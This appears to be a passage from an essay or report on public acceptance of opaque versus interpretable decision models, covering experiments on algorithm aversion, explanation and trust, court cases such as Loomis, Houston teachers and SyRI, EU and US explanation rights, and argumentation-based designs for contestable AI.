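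Real decisions also have more serious consequences than a small bonus. Since higher payments reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, officials who feel responsible for the outcome might check advice more carefully. But an official with a hundred files to finish by evening has less time to check each one. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study judged written cases, so they may respond differently at a patient's bedside.

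Participants in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they had a chance to discover the AI's weaknesses. Lenders and parole boards get much less feedback, and none about the people they turn down. When they turn someone down on an AI's advice, neither the decision-makers nor researchers can tell whether they were right to follow it.

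## Surveys and choice experiments on acceptance

Officials can reject a model's recommendation, but the people affected by their decisions rarely choose whether a model is used. Readable models and better explanations should make those decisions easier to accept if people object because the model is opaque, but most of their resistance may remain if they object for other reasons.

Researchers measure acceptance in different ways, and the results often disagree. Surveys record what people say they value when nothing depends on their answers. Trust scores record how people feel about a system, whether or not they use it. Choice experiments record what people do when money depends on their choices, usually only a few dollars.

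### Interpretability against accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one study, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, even if the AI performed accurately. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between an AI that made the decision and one that only advised a person, so leaving the decision to a person may not remove the demand for explanations.

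Parole differs from photo albums in many ways, so the researchers also varied the description of a single task, such as allocating vaccines. Raising the stakes increased the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and making the resource scarce increased it by 0.49.

People can rate interpretability as important without giving anything up for it, so another study asked a representative sample of 1,344 Americans to trade it off against accuracy. They used a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer favoured accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. This is consistent with the earlier ratings, because people can want more of both when the stakes are higher. The preference was mild, with the average only about a quarter of a standard deviation from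 the midpoint, so many answers probably favoured interpretability.

The slider offered an extreme choice, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well people understand it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more appealing. Real choices can be much closer, as in Catalonia, where the readable points score was almost as accurate as the boosted trees. The slider cannot measure how many people would accept such a small loss of accuracy for a rule they could read.

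Preferences also depend on the kind of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days and chose among three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explainability at least as much in the other scenarios, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects. A rejected applicant can use an explanation this way, while a patient with a suspected stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis. Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate public opinion well, but they had far more time to weigh the arguments than people who answer an online survey.

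### The illusion of understanding human decision-makers

People may object to opaque models partly because they overestimate how well they understand the humans the models replace. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this in three experiments with about 400 participants each. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a certain decision. Half of them first had to explain the process in detail:

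| Decision | Who decides | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Job interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the judge's reasoning lowered the average rating by more than two points, compared with less than one point for the algorithm, so the gap between the two almost disappeared. Participants apparently felt they understood the judge until they tried to explain how a judge assesses risk.

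The researchers attribute this illusion partly to projection, in which people work out how another person thinks by imagining what they would do themselves. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk and others that it is very hard. After the explanation task, ratings of the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy, but by only 0.48 among those told it was hard. The message made no significant difference to the fall in ratings of the algorithm. This pattern would be expected if people project, because those who doubt their own ability have less understanding to project onto the judge.

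The results weaken the objection that a machine is unacceptable because nobody understands it the way people understand a judge. But they concern only how well people feel they understand, and people may still have good reasons to prefer a judge, since a defendant can ask a judge a question and a higher court can require the judge to answer.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, connected the illusion to people's willingness to use an algorithm. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, people believed they understood doctors' decisions better than algorithms' decisions, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithms. A brief explanation of how an algorithm detects skin cancer made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. Since the researchers assigned the explanation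 at random, this is good evidence that people are reluctant partly because they feel they don't understand the algorithm. In one experiment the explanation made people as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor, but in another it closed only about half the gap, so people had other reasons for their reluctance.

They also tested two Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. One said that an algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. About 3.3% of people shown the first advertisement clicked on it, compared with 6.4% for the second. Clicks are real behaviour, unlike survey answers, but they do not show how many people installed the app or followed its advice.

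A phrase about shape, size and colour reveals almost nothing about how a neural network classifies a mole, so an institution could make a system more acceptable by offering such a phrase without making the system less opaque. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing they could get an explanation gave people a false sense of understanding, which could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds.

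*The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* reports that patients trusted an automated service for preparing intravenous drugs more when the consent form explained it. It suggests that hospitals could even just tell patients that explanations are available. That might well increase trust, but if few patients asked for the explanation, most would be no better able to notice a mistake.

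### Errors, control and individual circumstances

People also reject algorithms for reasons that have little to do with opacity. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play admissions officers and predict how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same students' performance from the same information. Only some participants first saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was one dollar for each of ten predictions that came close enough.

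Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions, but those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, yet they too chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing the model's errors consistently reduced confidence in it, while seeing larger human errors usually did not reduce confidence in the human.

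All the participants had received the same description of the model, so differences in opacity cannot explain why those who had seen its errors avoided it. Opacity may still have made the errors more alarming, because a person who cannot see why a model failed cannot judge whether the next case is similar. To test this, researchers would have to show participants the same errors from a readable model and an opaque one.

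*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. However, this control belonged to the forecaster. An admissions officer who can adjust a student's score may be happier with it, but that does not give the student any control.

The corresponding loss for the student is the chance to be heard. An institution can deny someone that chance even with a readable scorecard, by publishing every weight but refusing to consider an unusual case. One that uses an opaque model can still let applicants present their circumstances to an official with the power to overrule it. Surveys that ask only whether people want an explanation may miss this difference, because some respondents may want one mainly to get a hearing.

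People also worry that a machine will treat them as an average case. Chiara Longoni and colleagues, who studied resistance to medical AI, call this uniqueness neglect. A later meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and colleagues, covering more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, supports the idea that this worry matters. The studies compared preferences for AI and for humans, and coders rated the context of each one. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not require personal treatment, as in forecasting sales. Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition is missing.

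Opacity may affect both of these conditions, though it is not one of them. Someone who cannot see how a model works may doubt its ability or assume that it leaves out their circumstances. A faithful explanation could confirm that assumption. For example, a prisoner could learn from one that a risk score with 43 features uses no other information about them.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

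The evidence does not show a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. They measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 pounds in the first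 case and 149 in the second.

The effect also appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. Participants preferred the algorithm even though they received almost no information about how it worked. The researchers then asked 119 academics to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the academics expected the opposite.

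These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because participants in the advice experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier bonus studies, people who had seen no results also tended to choose the model over their own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

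Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, participants were slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. Reactions varied with the setting and the name given to the system, and have been changing quickly. The researchers also argue that the aversion often results from how it is studied. For example, an experiment that compares an algorithm with a trusted family doctor measures something different from one that compares it with a stranger.

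Few of these experiments resemble a high-stakes decision such as a parole hearing. A participant guessing weights can ignore the algorithm's advice and can lose at most a small bonus. People may welcome advice from an opaque algorithm but still refuse to let one decide whether they go free.

### Do explanations increase trust?

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The paper also gives the figure as 0.194. Its abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is weak by the paper's own scale. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

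The correlation also varies widely between studies. Based on the reported variation, the true correlation can be estimated to range from almost zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others. It does not establish what causes what, since people may find a system easier to understand because they already trust it. The selection of studies is another reason for caution, because Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies but report that 30 of the 90 measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation.

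Clinicians' reactions are similarly mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in two, and could raise or lower trust in another two, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. The remaining study was inconclusive. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians. In one of the studies with mixed results, doctors and pharmacists either skipped explanations, if they seemed too long or irrelevant, or used them to confirm what they already thought.

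Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations can make medical students' decisions worse when the algorithm is wrong, so higher trust is not always an improvement.

Interviews can reveal conditions for trust that a single score leaves out. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out a model that suggests treatments. The psychologists found it helpful to see how uncertain the model was and which answers counted for and against each suggestion. To trust the model, they needed both these explanations and continuing evidence of how well it performed, and they would trust it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview.

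### From trust to use

Studies report trust scores much more often than they record what people do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, 41 of them by asking people about their own attitudes. On a busy ward, a doctor may ignore a system she rated six out of seven for trust, or she may follow one she distrusts because her hospital requires it.

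Many people now consult AI about their health even though it is not yet interpretable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (August 2026) surveyed people who had used AI to diagnose themselves. They often treated agreement between the AI and their doctor as confirmation of the diagnosis. When the two disagreed, which was uncommon, few people sided with the AI. Most asked for clarification, compared the AI's answer with the doctor's explanation or saw another doctor. They were willing to use an opaque system as long as someone else could check it. However, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues concluded that people trust AI-generated medical advice too much even when its accuracy is low, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*.

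Patients who consult a chatbot choose to do so and can ask for a second opinion. Benefit claimants usually can't take their claim to another agency, and prisoners can't choose another parole board. They have to deal with the institution whether or not they accept its model, so their continued dealings with it are weak evidence of acceptance. Complaints and appeals are better evidence, but only from people who know that a model was involved.

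## Court cases and records of systems in use

Eric Loomis knew a model was involved in his case because the prosecutor and the judge both cited its score at his sentencing. His appeal is one of the best-known cases of a person getting a court to examine a model that affected them. Harm from such a system may come from its complexity, but it may also come from secrecy, bad data, or the use of a score for a purpose its makers never intended.

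### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

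Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check his COMPAS score, because its maker, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 previous arrests, so he could have corrected any mistakes in them. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required that judges receive a written warning. The warning must state that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that it may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

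Loomis could catch a wrong arrest count by checking the answers, but not a faulty calculation or an unreasonable weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem", since the lawyers on both sides could answer few questions about how it worked. The required warning does not solve this, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still can't tell whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

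Complexity was not the main obstacle. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that COMPAS is not a modern machine learning model. It condenses 137 questionnaire items into a few subscales and, according to its documentation, adds them up with two facts about age. The formula for violent reoffending is:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

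Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct Northpointe's model from Florida records. According to the documentation, the lowest scores at each age should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. The researchers also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether these were errors. Northpointe could have settled both points by disclosing the model. However, disclosure does not prevent data errors, which have also affected readable scoring systems. In at least one case, such errors led to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

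Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a three-rule list of the kind that Rudin compares with COMPAS. It predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
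- Otherwise, predict no.

The researchers used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. Across ten test sets, such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. Neither did much better than predicting that nobody would reoffend, which would have been right 54% of the time. Both methods also wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, so a readable rule is not necessarily fairer, but people can see what it counts. If Loomis's 12 arrests counted as prior offences, the third rule would have flagged him, and he could have argued that arrests without convictions should not count.

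### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher improved pupils' test results compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores. It divided each estimate by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and gave the lowest rating to teachers whose result was below −2. A teacher at −2.01 received a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference meant nothing. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

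SAS would not reveal its method to the teachers or the district, which never checked the scores. An expert for the teachers had much more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. A teacher would therefore have needed both the formula and the data behind every other teacher's score to check her own.

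In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district denied them a fair procedure by using value-added scores they could not check. It relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the laboratory no longer had them. The court reasoned that SAS, which produced the scores, could keep its trade secrets, but that the proper remedy was then to overturn the district's policy. Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017, before a final verdict. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the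 court's standards.

The court took an accurate score to mean one that SAS had calculated correctly from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate issue of whether the score measured good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they are rational. A teacher could therefore win the right to check the calculation but have no remedy if a correctly calculated score misjudged her.

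Both Loomis and the teachers faced secret scores, but the courts differed on how much the scores mattered. The Wisconsin judges accepted that COMPAS had not determined the sentence. The Texas court did not believe that an official hearing a dismissal case could freely disregard the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

### A Dutch fraud detector that judges could not inspect

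The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked files from several public bodies, gave points for suspicious patterns, and produced a risk report on anyone whose total passed a cut-off. One pattern was signs that two people registered at different addresses were living together. Officials could then investigate the person and keep the report for two years without telling them it existed.

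Civil rights groups sued, arguing among other things that SyRI used deep learning. The government replied that it was a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the risk model, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not verify the government's description. It assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it.

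The court accepted that fighting fraud was a strong enough reason to intrude on private life, but ruled that the SyRI law violated the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or tell whether SyRI linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The government had used the system only in neighbourhoods it considered problem districts. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

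The claimants won without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and the result did not depend on the model's complexity. When people are not allowed to see a decision tree, it is as hard for them to dispute as a neural network.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of it. The evidence about this model comes from hospital records. Researchers measure such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

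The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression with fixed weights, a fairly simple model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022, which uses boosted trees trained on local patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many false alarms.

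A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients develop it, and the model flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. It raises 400 correct alarms and 950 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms are wrong.

The more complex version did better, but it also had different training data, so its complexity may not be the reason. The first version's main fault was that its performance varied so much between hospitals, and many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Local tests could expose this fault without explaining any of the model's outputs, which supports the view that institutions should judge models by their results. But these tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. The second version's inputs include the drugs a patient has received, so it may partly detect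 that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Such an alarm would count as correct but give the doctor no new information. Knowing which inputs triggered the alarm would help a hospital notice this.

### How a deep network would have fared

COMPAS, the Houston scores, SyRI and the Epic models show that secrecy and careless use can make decisions impossible to contest. None of them is a deep network (in SyRI's case, according to the government's description), so they are not evidence of harm from deep learning. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman argues that the law already has tools for the first two of Burrell's kinds of opacity, since courts can order a company to disclose a secret model and call experts to interpret a technical one. For systems that remain opaque even to experts, he thinks society may need new forms of explanation, or may have to keep machines from making some decisions.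 The Houston case suggests that courts need to use even the existing tools carefully, since an expert with partial access could not reproduce the scores.

A deep network could pass the test that the Houston system failed. If a school district used a model with public weights and recorded its inputs and settings, an outside expert could rerun it and confirm a teacher's score. The teacher would then know that the network had processed the right data correctly, but not why it rated her badly. The Hague court also wanted to know which facts could justify a suspicion of fraud, but it could not have learned this from a network's weights.

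Newer disputes can also avoid the need to explain individual decisions. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, says that Workday's screening software helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California preliminarily allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. The central issue is whether the software disadvantages older applicants as a group. Statistics on who was rejected can help answer this question even if nobody can explain a particular rejection.

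### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them for a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The rules can therefore apply to a credit agency that only calculates the score, even though a bank makes the final decision.

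In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what a person must be told about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. The agency cited trade secrets and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

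The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell from it which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

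The operator of a neural network can supply part of this. It can change an applicant's income, run the model again and accurately report the effect of that change. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a refusal can be much harder, and the answer may no longer hold once the model is retrained. A selective answer can also mislead. Suppose 200 euros more in monthly income would have secured the contract, but so would changing the entry for the woman's sex. A company that reported only the income would be telling the truth but hiding the grounds for a discrimination complaint. The word "actually" in the judgment therefore sets a high standard, which a plausible story written by a language model after the decision would not meet.

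Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An official who gives her own reasons and says how she used the model could meet much of this duty, even if nobody can explain the model. The article excludes software that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so patients could not use this right to question most diagnostic tools.

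It is now uncertain when applicants can rely on Article 86. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is not one of those duties, and most of the Act has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponement appears to include the rules for classifying them. A rejected applicant who invokes it before December 2027 may therefore be told that it does not yet apply. The rights under the GDPR remain in force in the meantime.

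### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The Bureau can withdraw that guidance, but the regulation makes no exception for complex models.

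Even for a simple scorecard, the principal reason can depend on the comparison. The official commentary on the regulation accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, and another with the average among all applicants. Take the lender's scorecard and the refused applicant who has a job, no home and a missed payment. Anyone who scores exactly 25, the cut-off, must have all three features. Suppose that 80% of all applicants have a job, half own a home and 10% have missed a payment:

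| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Home | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payment | −25 | −25 | −2.5 |

The applicant falls short of those who just passed only on the home, by 20 points. The shortfall against all applicants is 22.5 points on the missed payment and 10 on the home. The lender could truthfully give either the home or the missed payment as the principal reason.

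A lender that uses a neural network can produce a similar ranking with a feature attribution, but that ranking too depends on the choice of comparison group, and there is no table of points to check it against. The notice is also less useful, because naming a factor such as "number of credit cards" does not tell an applicant whether to open an account or close one.

These rules are easier to satisfy than a requirement that people understand the whole model. An operator can usually list the data it used, test a few changes and name some influential factors. Proving that it left out nothing important is much harder, and the applicant cannot check this without access to the model or help from a regulator.

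### What the records leave out

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often models fail. People seldom sue over a system that treats them well, and those it treats badly can sue only if they know about it and can afford a case. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members. The woman in Austria, whose case was over a phone contract for 10 euros a month, was still in court more than five years after a judge first ruled in her favour. Most people would have given up or found another phone company. Many of the people SyRI flagged could not have sued over it because nobody told them they had been flagged.

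Published rulings overrepresent failures compared with successes, and they also miss the failures that nobody noticed. Settlements leave further gaps. The Houston case, for example, settled before a trial could establish how many scores were wrong. Even when courts reach a full judgment, they decide a legal question rather than a scientific one. The Wisconsin judges wrote that they were in no position to evaluate the reliability of the research on COMPAS. Studies that include every patient or prisoner over a period, like those of the Epic model and of RisCanvi in Catalonia, give a better estimate of how often a system is wrong, though they rarely record whether anyone tried to challenge the system.

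## Designs for AI that argues and accepts correction

An appeal can reverse a decision without changing the model behind it, so the next person in the same position may get the same wrong answer. Some researchers want systems that respond to an appeal as a reasonable official would. Such a system would give its reasons, consider any objection and, if the objection is good, change its view for that reason alone.

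### What a correction requires

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that refuses people who have had career breaks. Suppose one applicant objects that her break was parental leave. Her objection can change the decision only if the break, the stated reason for the refusal, actually caused it. The system also needs an identifiable part that treats a break as a sign of unsteady work, so that this part can be corrected. The correction should stop parental leave from counting against people without changing how the system treats debts.

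A trained network usually meets none of these conditions. A language model's written reasons may omit what drove its answer, as the tests with hints and altered loan applications showed. Few of its units stand for a single concept, so it has no entry for parental leave that someone could correct. Its weights also serve many cases at once. Suppose a model's output is

w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

and both weights are 1. A case with both features gets 2, but a reviewer says it should get 1. Gradient descent on that case lowers both weights equally, to 0.5. A case with only x1 now gets 0.5 instead of 1, although nobody objected to it. A system of rules could add an exception for cases with both features and leave the others as they were.

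### Arguments that attack and defend

Rules with exceptions contradict one another, so the system needs a way to decide which one prevails. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, use an argumentation framework, which has three parts: a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and a record of which are strong enough to defend against which. A set of arguments is acceptable if

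- no argument in the set attacks another one in it, and
- the set defends itself against every set of arguments that attacks it.

Their example is a bag of beans. Every bean drawn so far has been white, and a learner concludes that all beans from the bag are white. Then a black one turns up. In classical logic a single black bean refutes the rule. In an argumentation framework the rule can stay, as a reason that stronger reasons may defeat. After more draws, the learner has three arguments:

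- A: the bean is from this bag, so it is white.
- B: the bean is from this bag and small, so it is black.
- C: the bean is from this bag and wrinkled, so it is green.

For a small, smooth bean, A and B conflict. B describes a more specific group, which is a natural reason to treat it as stronger, so only B can defend itself against the other. The set containing only B is acceptable, and the system predicts black. It can also explain why it rejected white.

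For a small, wrinkled bean, B and C both defeat A, but neither is more specific than the other. Either is acceptable alone, but not both together, because they attack each other. Kakas and Michael call this a dilemma. The system can pass it to a person along with the argument for each colour, or look for more small, wrinkled beans to learn from.

A neural network might give a bean a 50% probability of being black and a 50% probability of being green, but those numbers would not show that the doubt came from two rules conflicting over the same bean. If the person decides that size matters more than texture, the system records that rule B, which concerns size, takes priority over rule C, which concerns texture. Large wrinkled beans are still classified as green and small smooth ones as black, and the result changes only for the kind of bean on which the two rules conflict.

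### Coaching a phone assistant

Michael, in *Machine Coaching*, applies this idea to software that learns from a user's objections. His example is an assistant that handles phone calls. Its initial rules include these:

- Monday to Friday are working days.
- From 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on a working day, the user is at work.
- Do not interrupt the user from midnight to 6 a.m.
- Do not interrupt the user in a meeting at work.
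- If a call comes when interruptions are forbidden, turn off the ringing.

One Tuesday at 11:30 a.m., the user's spouse calls during a meeting and the phone stays silent. The user asks why. The assistant cites the day, the time, the meeting and the rules that led it to conclude it must not interrupt. The user replies that it may interrupt when the spouse calls. The assistant finds the spouse's number, adds a rule that allows interruptions for calls from that number, and gives the new rule priority over the two that forbid interruptions. The phone will now ring if the spouse calls during a meeting but stay silent for a colleague.

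An assistant that learned only from behaviour would need to watch the user accept several such calls and then guess the reason. If the calls all came at night during a trip abroad, it might drop the ban on night-time interruptions for everyone. Coaching has a milder version of this problem. The user complained about a meeting, but the new rule also lets the spouse's calls ring at 3 a.m. But the user can read the rule, notice this and add an exception.

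Michael proves that, with high probability, an assistant can efficiently learn a policy whose reasoning its coach would accept in nearly all future situations. The guarantee holds if the coach's own rules have a single order of priority and the coach makes four kinds of objection: that they do not recognise a rule, that a rule is irrelevant, that the assistant has missed a rule, or that the assistant cannot answer a counterargument.

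The proof relies on a long run without objections. If the coach would object to a policy in at least 5% of situations, the chance that it gets through 90 random situations without an objection is at most

0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The full proof must also account for the assistant trying many versions of the policy, any of which could pass by chance.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the coach, who may be wrong. A prejudiced official could coach prejudice into a system, although others could then read it in the rules. The proof also assumes that the coach's rules stay fixed and that future situations resemble past ones. Michael recommends coaching for repetitive everyday tasks where mistakes do not have critical consequences, which excludes parole and most medical treatment.

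### Contestable and evaluative AI

People affected by high-stakes decisions more often want to contest them than to help a machine improve. Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system must be able to explain itself, exchange objections and replies, and correct the problems that a successful objection exposes. The person or machine that objects must give reasons.

In their loan example, someone who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only continuously employed people get loans. An applicant who took parental leave could contest the refusal itself, the step that classed her as not continuously employed because of her leave, or the whole model, because it disadvantages everyone who takes leave. A feature attribution would show her only that career breaks counted against her. The rules show that any break counts, whatever its cause, which is the definition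 she needs to challenge. The lender could then exempt breaks for parental leave or training. Leofante and colleagues present this as a research programme and say that combining the parts into complete systems will take considerable engineering.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes such a procedure from chatting with a model. For example, a system might recommend a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease and the drug treats that disease. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis but knows that the drug has failed in similar patients can attack only the second argument.

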